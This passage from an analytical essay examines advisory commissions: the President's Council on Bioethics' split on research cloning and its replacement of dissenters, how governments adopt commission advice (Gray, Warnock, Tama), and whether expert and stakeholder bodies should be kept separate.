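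The panels may also have left out some of the people who would have objected. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, claims that at least five of seven federal panels on embryo or fetal research were overwhelmingly biased against its view. The institute is a party to the dispute, and a panel can hear a position fairly and still reject it. But a panel with no committed opponent of embryo research could not have recorded a dissent from one.

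The Council's first subject was human cloning. In research cloning, scientists put the DNA of an ordinary body cell into an egg, let the embryo grow for a few days, and destroy it to collect stem cells, which they hope to use against disease. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) followed twelve 90-minute discussions in six months. The members all opposed cloning to produce children. On research cloning, ten recommended a four-year moratorium and seven wanted to allow the work under strict regulation. One of the 18 members took no position, according to PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002). He was the law professor Stephen Carter, who resigned two months later.

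The members wrote that they did not want to bury their differences in a "spurious consensus". Each side wrote its own case in the first person and had to say what people owe to the embryo, the sick and society. Among the supporters of research, most thought an early embryo deserved special respect, but a few did not. An appendix contained signed statements from individual members.

### What the vote concealed

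The President's Council on Bioethics' *Fifth Meeting* (2002), a transcript of the session at which Kass released the report, shows how the count of ten to seven could mislead. Michael Sandel, a Harvard philosopher in the minority, pointed to a table of members' actual preferences. Seven wanted a ban on research cloning, seven wanted regulated research, and only three wanted a moratorium. The seven who wanted a ban had joined those three to form the majority of ten.

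Ten of the 17 wanted to stop the research for now, but a different ten opposed the kind of ban the House of Representatives had passed the year before. A news outlet could accurately have reported either result, and CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban* emphasised the second.

The published reasons also showed what might change the outcome. The three members in the middle were apparently Francis Fukuyama, a political economist, Paul McHugh, a psychiatrist, and Rebecca Dresser, a law professor. McHugh accepted using the cells in principle but feared that laboratories would turn some women into "egg factories", that someone might grow fetuses for their organs, and that cloned people could pass on new genetic diseases. Dresser thought the country had not agreed enough to go ahead and that scientists did not yet know whether they needed cloned embryos at all. A senator who read their statements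 could see that protection for egg donors or new laboratory results might win them over. Such changes would not have moved Meilaender, who wanted a lasting ban and accepted the moratorium as the best available substitute.

It is less clear that the discussions changed anyone's vote. Early in the Council's work, the journalist Ronald Bailey predicted from the members' writings that they would oppose research cloning by ten to eight. He was off by one vote because Carter stayed silent. But totals can hide changes in both directions, and some members were hard to predict. The Washington Post had listed Fukuyama among the conservatives and Dresser among the liberals, yet they ended up with nearly the same view.

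Bailey's success bears on the charge that Bush had stacked the Council. In *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that the White House had carefully chosen the members to reflect the president's opposition to abortion. Sandel disagreed, saying Bush could easily have guaranteed support for a ban and had not. Both may be partly right, since a president can appoint serious opponents, let them speak freely, and still know roughly how the vote will go.

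### The scientists' objections

In 2002 the scientists in the minority praised the way the Council worked. Michael Gazzaniga, a neuroscientist, said nobody had blocked any point of view. Janet Rowley, a geneticist, admired the openness but complained that the Council had no experts in the research among its members to answer questions as they came up.

Two later reports strained these relations. Blackburn and Rowley (2004), in *Reason as Our Guide*, objected to the science in both. Elizabeth Blackburn was a cell biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and had been in the minority with Rowley. Their main complaints were:

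- **Ageing research.** *Beyond Therapy*, published in 2003, suggested that the research aims at immortality, and quoted a scientist who hoped to keep people alive forever. Blackburn and Rowley asked for quotations from more typical researchers, who want to prevent the diseases of old age. The Council declined.
- **Fertility.** The same report stressed a "profound and mysterious" link between long life and low fertility. The scientific literature available to the Council showed that no biological mechanism necessarily connects the two.
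- **Choosing embryos.** Readers could conclude that parents would soon select embryos for intelligence, which the report mentioned only in passing was unlikely.
- **Adult stem cells.** The President's Council on Bioethics' *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004) did not make clear how little scientists understood most adult stem cells, apart from those that form blood. This mattered because researchers can collect adult cells without destroying embryos, so readers might think the embryos unnecessary.

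These complaints from Blackburn and Rowley are mostly about emphasis. They acknowledged that the Council had mentioned some of the facts they wanted readers to notice. But emphasis can mislead too, and they pointed out that a magazine article about *Beyond Therapy* had already told its readers that longer life comes with infertility.

On 27 February 2004 the White House ended the terms of Blackburn and William May, an ethicist who had also voted to allow the research. A few days later, Kass defended the Council in *We Don't Play Politics with Science* (Washington Post, 2004) and described the stem cell report as "unanimous". Two days later, Blackburn and Rowley published their objections to the report.

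Kass replied in an interview with Zorich (*A Bush Bioethics Brawl*, 2004) that every member had always known they could add a personal statement in dissent, and that Blackburn had signed both reports without doing so. But Blackburn said she had submitted a dissenting opinion and the Council had left it out, according to *President's Council on Bioethics* (2004), an account of the affair by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group.

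Blackburn and Kass may have been describing the same messages. The online magazine Slate reports that Blackburn e-mailed Kass about the wording of drafts, and she might have considered her comments dissent while he considered them suggestions for editing. Whatever happened, two of the people who signed a "unanimous" report thought it gave a misleading picture of the science, so their signatures showed little more than that they had not refused to sign.

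Personal statements also help readers judge moral disagreements more than scientific ones. A reader can compare two statements about the moral status of an embryo and decide which is more persuasive, but most readers can't check the biology in two statements about whether longer life reduces fertility. The Council needed to settle the fertility question in the main text by reviewing the literature with someone who knew it. A signed objection would at least have warned readers that the scientists disputed the passage. One member did use a personal statement to object on scientific grounds in the 2005 white paper *Alternative Sources of Pluripotent Stem Cells*. The member attacked proposals for obtaining stem cells by other means and called one of them a "sideshow".

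### Replacing the dissenters

Kass wrote that Blackburn's views had nothing to do with her departure. He said the Council was moving away from her areas of expertise, such as genetics and reproduction, and towards work on the brain (American Medical News, 2004). May said he had always planned to serve for only two years. Blackburn had missed about half the meetings. Rowley, who shared her objections, kept her seat.

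The choice of new members makes this explanation harder to accept. Benjamin Carson, Diana Schaub and Peter Lawler replaced Blackburn, May and Carter. Carson was a brain surgeon, which fits the new focus, but Schaub and Lawler were political scientists. Slate found that Schaub had called cloning "an evil" in print and that Carson had signed a petition against all human cloning. Lawler said he did not oppose research cloning, though he strongly opposed abortion. Caplan and more than 170 other bioethicists and medical experts protested in a letter to the president that the new members probably shared the views of the majority and its chairman.

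If all three did, a second vote on research cloning would have gone 13 to 5 instead of 10 to 7. A reader who compared the two votes might think the case for research had weakened, when only the membership had changed. The same caution applies to any standing commission whose dissents become rarer after new appointments.

Whatever the motive, removing a dissenter may also make others more careful. Blackburn feared that scientists who saw the Council as biased would hesitate to present their research to it. The statement in the 2005 white paper shows that members, at least, still felt able to object strongly.

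### Does dissent weaken advice?

Capron, the staff director who defended the open meetings of an earlier bioethics commission, argues that a commission's only real power is persuasion, and that unanimity makes it more persuasive. He does not want commissions to hide their arguments, and thinks a well-written report can present every side fully and still state what the members agree on.

Dresser, who served on Kass's Council, accepts in *Inclusion, Access, and Civility in Public Bioethics* (2017) that seeking consensus may be best for a body that makes policy, but warns that it can produce "bland and anemic" bioethics.

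The Council's split does not seem to have reduced its influence over the law much. Congress enacted neither recommendation on research cloning, but it had already debated cloning twice without passing a law. Caplan complained that Bush had settled and promoted his own positions on cloning and stem cells without waiting for the Council's advice. In Pronin's model, members compromise when dissent might lose them the government's support. These members had little support to lose, so the model suggests they had little reason to compromise.

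The Council also could not have published a strong unanimous recommendation on research cloning. Its members all agreed that a society must be neither callous towards the sick nor cavalier about early human life, but that principle was too general to draft a law from. Realistically, the Council could only have replaced its two clear recommendations with a single vague one.

Capron's argument is stronger where members are close enough to agree on something specific. The Council later made what Kass called near-unanimous recommendations about regulating reproductive technology, and a legislator can use such recommendations without choosing between experts. But formal dissents don't necessarily keep a commission's proposals from becoming law. The UK's Warnock committee printed several dissents in 1984, and most of its main proposals were still enacted.

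Unanimous reports also persuade readers who don't know that disagreements were left out. Capron's own commission published its 1981 report on the definition of death without recording a disagreement among its staff. Readers who later learn of such an omission have reason to doubt the commission's other unanimous reports, including those that reflected real agreement.

All 17 voting members of Kass's Council opposed cloning to produce children, though they gave different weight to the reasons. Their agreement is easier to believe because they disagreed publicly about research cloning in the same report.

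## Uptake: whether governments act on the advice

A government can adopt a commission's recommendation as a law or regulation. Judges, doctors and companies can also follow it without a law, and a report may change how people think about a question even if nobody does what it recommends. A commission can have one of these kinds of influence without the others. For example, the EU's expert group on AI had more influence on the language of the AI Act than on its rules.

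Adoption is a poor measure of good advice, although it is the easiest kind of influence to count. Suppose one commission makes ten recommendations, and the ministry carries out only the nine it had already planned. The commission has an adoption rate of 90 percent even though it changed nothing. If another commission recommends ten things that nobody in the ministry had considered, and the ministry adopts three, that commission has changed policy three times with an adoption rate of only 30 percent.

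Governments also adopt bad advice. British ministers readily accepted the Southwood Working Party's opinion that mad cow disease was most unlikely to affect people, and the opinion was wrong. Governments may not act on good advice because it is expensive or a powerful group opposes it.

### Ten reports from the same members

The first US bioethics commission allows a useful comparison because almost the same people wrote ten reports on different subjects. Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects in 1974, two years after the public learned that government doctors had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor Black men in Alabama. The law required exactly five of the eleven members to be researchers who worked with human subjects. The other six were three lawyers, two ethicists and a social worker, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Past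 Commissions and Advisory Boards* (1995). Two members died and nobody replaced them, but the membership otherwise stayed the same until the commission closed in 1978.

Gray (1995) traced what happened to the reports of the National Commission and its successor, the President's Commission, in *Bioethics Commissions*. He searched databases for mentions of each report in court cases, medical journals, law reviews and the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. In 1993 he also sent questionnaires to former members and staff, and received 12 replies from the National Commission and 14 from the President's Commission.

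Gray had been on the staff of the National Commission and a long-term consultant to the President's Commission. He left his own opinions out of the survey results, but acknowledged that his experience influenced how he interpreted them and that his methods were unlikely to draw out the most critical views.

Gray asked 12 National Commission respondents which reports had a critical impact on public policy and which were collecting dust. The table shows how many named each report.

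| Subject of report | Critical impact on policy | Collecting dust |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the fetus | 11 | 1 |
| Institutional review boards, the committees that check planned research on people | 10 | 0 |
| Ethical principles for research (the Belmont Report) | 9 | 0 |
| Research on children | 7 | 0 |
| Research on prisoners | 6 | 0 |
| Psychosurgery | 4 | 7 |
| Research on people in institutions for the "mentally infirm" | 2 | 4 |
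| Public access to research proposals | 2 | 6 |
| Future effects of biomedical advances | 0 | 8 |
| Ethics of government health services | 0 | 10 |

Membership hardly changed between reports, so it cannot fully explain these differences. But Gray classed the last three reports in the table as failures, and found that no appointee had particular expertise or interest in their subjects. The members put little work into these reports. They wrote ten pages of the thick volume on future advances, and the rest was appendices.

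A commission probably does need members who know and care about each subject, but the figures may also reflect how much politicians already cared about it. Congress had suspended government-funded research on fetuses until the commission reported, and two of the senators behind that compromise influenced who became a member. Politicians who cared that much about a subject were likely both to want suitable members and to act on the report. Nobody in Congress was waiting in the same way for advice on the ethics of health services.

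The report on people in mental institutions shows that suitable members are not enough to make a government act on a commission's advice. Gray thought that whoever chose the members had this subject in mind, along with fetuses and children. In 1993 most respondents still considered the recommendations sound, but the health department never put them into its regulations. Other agencies paid for most of the research, and hospitals were already moving patients out of institutions, which left few people to press for the report's adoption.

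The report on prisoners had the opposite problem. Half of the respondents thought it had a critical impact on policy, but some of them considered it illogical or too paternalistic. They also disagreed about whether ending most research in prisons was good. The report would still count as a success if judged only by how many of its recommendations were adopted.

### Twenty-one people in eleven seats

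The President's Commission, which worked from 1980 to 1983, had a much less stable membership. The law that created it gave members terms of different lengths, and eight of the eleven left in 1982, after Ronald Reagan became president. In all, 21 people held the eleven seats, and only three served throughout.

The President's Commission had a stronger staff. Its chairman, Morris Abram, was a lawyer whose main experience of the subject was as a patient who had received experimental treatment. He relied on his staff director, Alexander Capron, who hired philosophers, lawyers, doctors and sociologists. Gray thought the staff probably had better professional credentials than the members. The staff developed the ideas and tried to persuade the members, whereas members of the National Commission had gone through drafts line by line to check that the staff had recorded what had been agreed.

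Gray asked which influences had helped or harmed each report. Across all ten reports, respondents from the National Commission named its membership as a major positive influence 31 times and as a negative one 13 times. For the President's Commission, the figures were 14 and 27. Most replies about the President's Commission came from staff, who may have had a low opinion of the members they worked for.

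*Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983), by the President's Commission, was still the most influential report of either body by some measures. It received 41 of the 108 citations to the commission's reports in court cases and the Federal Register, including citations in three Supreme Court cases.

| President's Commission report | Court citations | Federal Register citations | Respondents (of 14) who saw a critical impact on policy |
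|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* | 36 | 5 | 12 |
| *Protecting Human Subjects* | 0 | 37 | 2 |
| *Splicing Life* (genetic engineering) | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| *Making Health Care Decisions* | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| *Defining Death* | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| *Compensating for Research Injuries* | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *Screening and Counseling for Genetic Conditions* | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *Securing Access to Health Care* | 0 | 0 | 4 |
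| *Whistleblowing in Biomedical Research* | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| *Implementing Human Research Regulations* | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The measures give different results for several reports. All 37 citations to *Protecting Human Subjects* came from one recommendation, that every federal agency should use the same rules for research on people. The government took about ten years to adopt it. This was a large practical change, but only two respondents thought the report had a critical impact, perhaps because the recommendation raised no interesting ethical question. Most states changed their laws to follow *Defining Death*, but it had only seven citations because Gray's databases did not cover state legislation.

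Citations can also have little to do with a commission's reports. More than half of the court citations to the National Commission came from lawsuits over a swine flu vaccine, in which the courts mentioned only that officials had consulted the commission about informed consent. Gray warned against using the citation counts to compare the two commissions because the legal database began in 1981, three years after the National Commission closed.

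*Deciding to Forego* succeeded even though the commission finished it after most of its members had changed. Congress had not asked for the report, and the members and staff chose the subject after their work on *Defining Death* raised questions about dying patients. Judges and hospitals were already facing such cases and could use the report immediately, without new legislation or much money.

The change of members did more harm to *Securing Access to Health Care*, which came out the same year. Former staff complained that Reagan's appointees had weakened its language. The appointees disagreed with their predecessors about the subject, and they arrived after the staff had done much of the work. This is fairly good evidence that the change of members altered the report, because the subject and most of the staff stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence about uptake, since the Reagan administration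 would probably have rejected a stronger report too.

### Consensus at the staff's expense

*Defining Death* (1981) recommended that the law recognise a person as dead when the whole brain has permanently stopped working, even if a machine keeps the heart and lungs going. Some staff thought the commission had not dealt properly with other definitions. Philosophers had proposed, for instance, that a person dies when the parts of the brain that support consciousness permanently stop working.

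One former staff member told Gray that Capron had fixed ideas and that "staff dissent was largely suppressed". Another thought the commission had set out to defend the view most experts were coming to share, even if no theory supported it. Both complaints are anonymous and come from people who lost an argument, but Gray notes that published critics later raised similar objections. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics published a white paper on controversies about the same question.

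The omission may have helped the report succeed. State legislators needed a definition that doctors and courts could apply, and a long account of the philosophical problems would have given opponents something to quote. But the omission also left legislators unable to judge how strong the objections were. The report also had some luck with publicity. It came out on the day that members of Congress introduced a constitutional amendment defining when human life begins, and because of the coincidence, Capron and a commissioner appeared on national television that night.

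### Making agencies answer

The law that created the National Commission required the health secretary to answer its recommendations in writing and give reasons for rejecting any. Gray considered this rule particularly important for the commission's proposals on regulation. He noticed that none of his respondents mentioned it when explaining the commission's successes, perhaps because they took it for granted.

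The President's Commission had a similar power over every federal agency. An agency had 60 days to publish a recommendation and invite public comment, then 180 days from publication to act on it or explain why action was inappropriate.

Agencies had a duty to respond to *Compensating for Research Injuries* by a deadline, but the commission could not enforce it. Only Congress could punish an agency for missing the deadline, and the commission closed the year after the report came out. Because the commission could not enforce the duty, it was easy to forget, and Gray reports that staff partly blamed the report's failure on the lack of one. The proposals also had opponents among researchers, and the commission had found fewer injuries than people expected.

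A duty to respond makes it harder for officials to ignore a report quietly, but it does not make them agree with it, as the fate of the recommendations on mental institutions shows. Still, the rule requires few resources and works the same way whoever the commission's members are. Readers can at least tell from an agency's reasons whether it rejected the report's facts, its values or the cost of its recommendations.

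### Who judges the commissions successful

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which President Clinton set up in 1995, made too many recommendations to follow easily. RAND's review of its contribution to public policy, *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003), counts 120 in six reports on subjects such as cloning and research on people with mental disorders.

An adoption rate for the commission's 120 recommendations would mean little unless they were weighted by importance, because a request to clarify a consent form would count as much as a request to ban the cloning of children. In 1997 the commission asked Congress for a temporary ban on cloning to produce a child, but Congress never passed one. Clarifying a dozen consent forms would have raised the rate more than passing that ban.

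In *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, Wolf, Charo and colleagues say that the RAND review and the National Academies volume containing Gray's study document the commissions' influence on researchers, agency guidelines, professional societies, public debate, and state and federal law. They also credit the Clinton commission with informing current policies on stored human tissue and on research in poor countries. Someone searching for new statutes could easily miss these effects.

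However, much of this favourable evidence comes from people close to the commissions. Elisa Eiseman prepared the RAND review for the bioethics commission itself, and Gray had worked for both of the bodies he studied. Wolf and her colleagues were arguing for a new commission, and the group included Capron and Rebecca Dresser, a former member of the President's Council. Insiders know about changes that outsiders would overlook, but they also have reason to think their work mattered.

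In *A Broader Bioethics*, Schwartz names only two reports from US bioethics commissions that indisputably transformed public policy, the Belmont Report and *Defining Death*. Gray found two citations to the Belmont Report in the Federal Register, nine in law reviews and none by courts, although all 12 of his respondents thought it had significantly influenced bioethics. Schwartz argues that citation counts overlook other kinds of influence, such as drawing attention to a subject. The President's Council had some influence of this kind, though Congress enacted neither of its recommendations on research cloning.

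Schwartz also suggests that governments so often ignore these bodies because the commissions work at arm's length from the officials they advise, as US bioethics commissions have done. Closer cooperation might produce advice that fits the choices officials face, but it would make the advice less independent. An official could raise the adoption rate by steering a commission towards what the department already wants, in which case the higher rate would reflect worse advice.

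### How the Warnock committee's limit became law

British ministers appointed the Warnock committee in 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Its chair, Mary Warnock, was a philosopher with no medical training. The members included several doctors, a developmental biologist, a theologian, a lawyer and people from social work. They had to advise on fertility treatment and on whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on human embryos.

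Three members of the committee opposed all embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. Two members dissented from the majority's proposals on surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else. The committee printed all these objections in its 1984 report.

The majority recommended allowing scientists to study an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new public authority. Anne McLaren, the developmental biologist, explained to the other members that a line of cells called the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, appears at about 15 days. Before then, an embryo can still split into twins. Warnock wanted the law to set the limit as a number of days because anyone could count them.

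The mixture of members probably helped. McLaren could show where embryos change, but she could not determine from the science when research becomes wrong. Warnock and the other lay members had to find a limit that the public could understand and a court could enforce. It also mattered that the limit restricted scientists very little, since nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for close to 14 days until 2016.

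Parliament was hostile to the proposal at first. In February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, and its opponents stopped it only by using up the available time. Scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body that applied the 14-day limit, and researchers and patients campaigned for the work. In April 1990, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made the limit law later that year.

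A researcher who measured uptake in 1986 would have called the recommendation a failure. The report and the committee's membership were the same in 1990, so membership cannot explain why MPs changed their minds. It may have helped the proposal last until then, since Warnock had joined the House of Lords in 1985 and could defend it there.

Parliament acted much faster on surrogacy. In January 1985 newspapers reported that a British woman had been paid to carry a baby for a foreign couple, and within months Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies. The majority of the committee had wanted to ban non-profit agencies too, but Parliament left those legal, which was closer to what the two dissenters had proposed. Governments can therefore take up proposals from a dissent, and a researcher who checks only the majority's recommendations will miss this.

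The US health department's Ethics Advisory Board had already proposed the 14-day limit for government-funded research in 1979. The Institute of Medicine's list of the board's members included doctors, lawyers, an ethicist, a theologian and a department-store executive, so the two bodies had a fairly similar mix. But according to Gray, the department closed the board in 1980 to use its money elsewhere. Government funding for IVF research required the board's approval, so closing the board blocked that funding for more than a decade. The two countries' very different abortion politics probably explain more of the contrast than the membership does.

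### Crises, mandates and famous names

Case studies like these cannot show how much each cause usually matters. In the first systematic count, which covered 99 US presidential commissions, the government had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. The political scientist Jordan Tama later studied all 51 commissions that reported on US national security between 1981 and 2006 in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011).

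He measured influence partly by checking whether the government adopted a commission's main proposals, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, including commission members, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95, and scores ranged from 1.33 for a commission on women in the armed forces to 4.61 for the 9/11 Commission.

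Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, expected three conditions to increase a commission's influence:

- **A crisis.** A disaster or scandal puts politicians under pressure to change something, and a commission can supply the proposal.
- **A president or agency as sponsor.** The executive branch can appoint members faster than Congress can, and they tend to be less divided by party.
- **A narrow mandate.** Members can agree more easily on one problem, and can campaign for a few proposals.

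*The Impact of National Security Commissions*, the statistical chapter of Tama's (2011) book, tested his three conditions against the rival explanation that commissions have more impact when their members have more expertise. The results supported his conditions, and he concluded that most commissions owe their influence more to political credibility than to specialised knowledge. He considers a commission credible when its members are independent, well known and drawn from both parties, so that a politician can support their unanimous report without seeming partisan.

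If this holds for technology, the members who get a report adopted may not be the ones who make it accurate. A former senator can reassure Congress about a proposal on AI without knowing whether its technical claims are true. But national security commissions often recommend reorganising government departments, a subject that former senators understand. A legislator deciding on safety tests for AI models might care more about the members' technical knowledge.

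The effect of a crisis is clearest with the Hart-Rudman Commission, led by two former senators. In January 2001 it warned of a direct attack on American citizens at home and proposed a new homeland security agency. The press and the new president largely ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman turned the proposal into a bill, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. A congressional aide said that the department would not exist without the commission (*Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, The Wilson Quarterly, 2011).

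The members and their report did not change between January 2001 and November 2002. The law passed only about two months before Tama's two-year limit ended, so if the attacks had come a year later, the same proposal would have counted as a failure by his measure.

It is harder to tell whether reforms that follow a commission appointed after a crisis would have happened without it. Tama used interviews to check. In 2004 President Bush appointed the Robb-Silberman Commission, mainly to reduce criticism over the weapons that American troops had failed to find in Iraq. It made 74 proposals, including one to merge parts of the FBI into a national security service. The FBI's director opposed the merger, but Bush overruled him. Several officials, including one from the FBI, said the change happened because of the commission, and they had less reason to flatter it than its own members did.

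Bush had also ordered every agency head to tell a White House adviser how they would carry out each proposal, and she met them often to press for action. The bioethics commissions were also owed a response, but nobody with power enforced that duty. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama argues that presidents can use commissions to assert control over agencies. A president who appoints a commission for this purpose will adopt more of its advice, which may partly explain why executive commissions score well.

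The 9/11 Commission had the highest score despite its broad mandate from Congress. Its members were unanimous and campaigned for their proposals long after they reported. The US National Security Commission on AI also had a broad mandate from Congress, and no disaster had prompted it, so under Tama's conditions it would be expected to have little influence. Its members partly made up for these disadvantages by drafting clauses that legislators could copy.

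Reviewers questioned how well the scores measure influence. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a discussion of the book, Loch Johnson compared two commissions. The one on intelligence scored 2.78, although Johnson thought it had prompted many unexciting but important changes inside the agencies. The one on terrorism scored higher, at 3.08, although the government had adopted none of its main proposals a year and a half later. Johnson had worked for the intelligence commission, so he was not a neutral judge, but he also pointed out that some scores came from as few as two interviews.

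Tama replied that officials would have taken hidden changes into account in their ratings. He also defended counting a proposal as a success when the government adopts it, even if it never works as intended, because most commissions have closed by the time anyone carries out their advice. Amy Zegart, who counted only proposals that agencies had implemented, found that intelligence commissions achieved very little in the 1990s. Their findings differ partly because she studied a period with no crisis comparable to the 2001 attacks.

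Researchers also mean different things by "crisis". Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) reviewed studies of how crises change policy and found that the concepts remained ambiguous and that researchers paid little attention to politics. Tama defines a crisis as a disaster or a government scandal. This definition is easy to apply, but it fits AI less well because a new model can alarm legislators without causing either.

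### Sitting politicians or retired ones

More than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied issued unanimous reports. Former secretary of state James Baker, who helped lead the Iraq Study Group, told him that it helps to appoint "has-beens", since they have no political ambitions left. The group's ten members had an average age of 74 and agreed on a full strategy for Iraq in 2006. President Bush rejected its main proposals, but Barack Obama based his plan on them and carried it out as president.

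Obama later appointed a commission on the federal debt in which 12 of the 18 members were serving in Congress, hoping they would build support there for its proposals. Only 11 members supported the final plan, and Congress did not adopt it. Tama thinks respected former members of Congress would have been better at building support because they would not have faced the same pressure from their parties. He also attributes the failure to other factors, including the lack of a crisis and the proposals' effect on people's taxes and benefits.

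Under President Reagan, Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, led a commission that won support in Congress for a disputed nuclear missile. Henry Kissinger led another, on Central America. Tama writes in *Why some national security panels have worked better than others* that leading Democrats thought Kissinger too divisive from the start. Several of his commission's members dissented on important points, and Congress did not approve its main recommendations. But Scowcroft's commission also consulted Democratic leaders more closely while it worked, which is easier with a less divisive chairman but not guaranteed.

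The National Commission's experience suggests that unanimity is less essential. The commission published dissents in its reports on fetuses and children, which were two of its four clear successes. Its members had argued at length in public, partly about abortion, and had dinner together during each two-day meeting. Some members told Gray that the reports succeeded partly because the commission was willing to print disagreements rather than settle for a bland consensus.

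## Separate bodies for experts and for stakeholders

A government can ask a body of experts what the facts are, ask a separate body what the affected groups want, and combine the answers itself. The experts then have less reason to bargain over wording, and a consumer representative does not have to debate toxicology with a company's toxicologist. Readers also know whether they are reading a finding or a statement of what the affected groups want. The EU's expert group on AI included both experts and interest groups, and its text did not show which passages were findings and which were compromises.

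In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as a "science court". Scientists on opposite sides of a technical dispute would argue before judges from other scientific fields, who would publish their view of the facts and leave the decision to politicians. The US government considered a trial run in the 1970s but never held one. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council told US regulators to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it. But it advised against giving the two jobs to separate organisations, because assessors need to know which questions the regulators face. The EU did separate the two jobs after the mad cow crisis. Its food safety authority, created in 2002, assesses risks, while the European Commission and national governments decide what to allow.

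The two-body design assumes that facts can be separated from values, at least well enough for different people to handle each, and that whoever makes the decision will listen to both bodies.

### Who decides what counts as a fact?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and law, examined the scientists who advise US regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She argued that no ready-made line separates science from policy. People draw the line, and their choice is political because a question labelled "scientific" goes to the experts and everyone else loses their say. Companies, campaigners and agencies therefore each try to put the line where it helps them. Jasanoff still saw a role for expert committees, which she thought worked best when scientists and officials negotiated where the line should go.

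The philosopher Richard Rudner had made a related argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so a scientist who accepts the claim has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a question of values.

Suppose an expert panel must vote on whether to declare an AI model dangerous, and every member puts the chance that it is dangerous at 30 percent. Members who think missing a real danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm should vote yes whenever the chance is above 10 percent. Members who think it is only one and a half times as bad should vote yes only when the chance is above 40 percent. The panel splits even though its members agree on how likely the danger is.

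Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists should report the 30 percent and let someone else choose the threshold. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability is also accepting a claim, since she must decide that she has tested enough to trust the figure. Rudner was right, but that is a smaller value judgement than choosing the threshold, and a reader who dislikes it can still apply a different threshold to the figure.

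This reply also weakens Jasanoff's objection, because a blurred line between facts and values does not make every question equally political. How far maize pollen travels is much closer to a pure question of fact than whether a farmer deserves compensation for it. But the reply doesn't address the choice of questions, since a panel could estimate one danger very carefully and never look at another.

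Stakeholders may also know facts that the experts lack. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British officials told sheep farmers in Cumbria that a ban on selling their animals would last about three weeks. Their scientists expected the soil to lock up the radioactive caesium, as clay does. But the hill farms had acid, peaty soil, so the grass kept taking up caesium, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that the scientists had ignored much of what they knew about their land and flocks. If those farmers had sat on a separate body for interests and values, they could have complained about lost income without anyone correcting the scientists' assumption about the soil. An expert body that knows whom to invite can avoid this by holding hearings.

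The second premise can fail more simply, because a minister with two reports can quote only the one she prefers, or decide before the second arrives.

### Two British bodies and one set of crops

In the early 2000s two UK bodies advised on genetically modified (GM) crops. One, the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), is a committee of scientists that advises ministers on whether releasing a particular GM organism would harm people or the environment. Ministers replaced most of ACRE's members in 1999 after complaints about the members' links with biotechnology companies.

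The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, which existed from 2000 to 2005, worked beside a technical commission and dealt with wider social and ethical questions. Its roughly 20 members included Paul Rylott of the GM seed company Aventis and Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, a group critical of the technology. It also included farmers and scientists, so it was a mixed commission rather than a pure stakeholder body.

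The main dispute was about crops that survive a powerful weedkiller. Researchers planted half of each trial field with a GM crop and half with a conventional one, then counted the weeds and insects. While the trials were running, the biotechnology commission published *Crops on Trial* (2001). Its members agreed that the results would be necessary but not sufficient for a decision on commercial growing, and they called for a public debate.

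ACRE gave its advice on the results in January 2004. It concluded that growing the GM beet and spring oilseed rape as in the trials would harm farmland wildlife by leaving fewer weeds, while the GM maize would not. Ministers followed this advice crop by crop in March. (Nobody grew the maize commercially, because its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks.)

The maize result also illustrates Jasanoff's point. The GM maize compared well partly because most farmers in the trials sprayed their conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. Scientists could compare the GM maize with farming as it was, farming after the ban, or organic farming, but choosing which comparison to use was not purely a scientific question. A study in *Nature* estimated that the ban would reduce the GM maize's advantage but not remove it.

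The biotechnology commission found it harder to agree on its next report on GM crops, in November 2003. If pollen from a GM field reaches an organic farm, the organic farmer may have to sell the harvest at a lower price. The members agreed that farmers would need rules to keep the crops apart, but they split over liability for such losses. Largely the same people wrote both reports, so membership can't explain why they agreed on one and not the other. They split over liability because a liability rule decides who pays, whereas their earlier call for more debate put little burden on anyone.

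ACRE could tell ministers which crops to refuse and give them the scientific grounds that EU law required for a refusal. It had no mandate to advise on whether the country wanted GM crops or who should bear the losses. The commission could raise those questions and show ministers where stakeholders' interests diverged, but could not settle them. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the GM industry would have to fund any compensation scheme.

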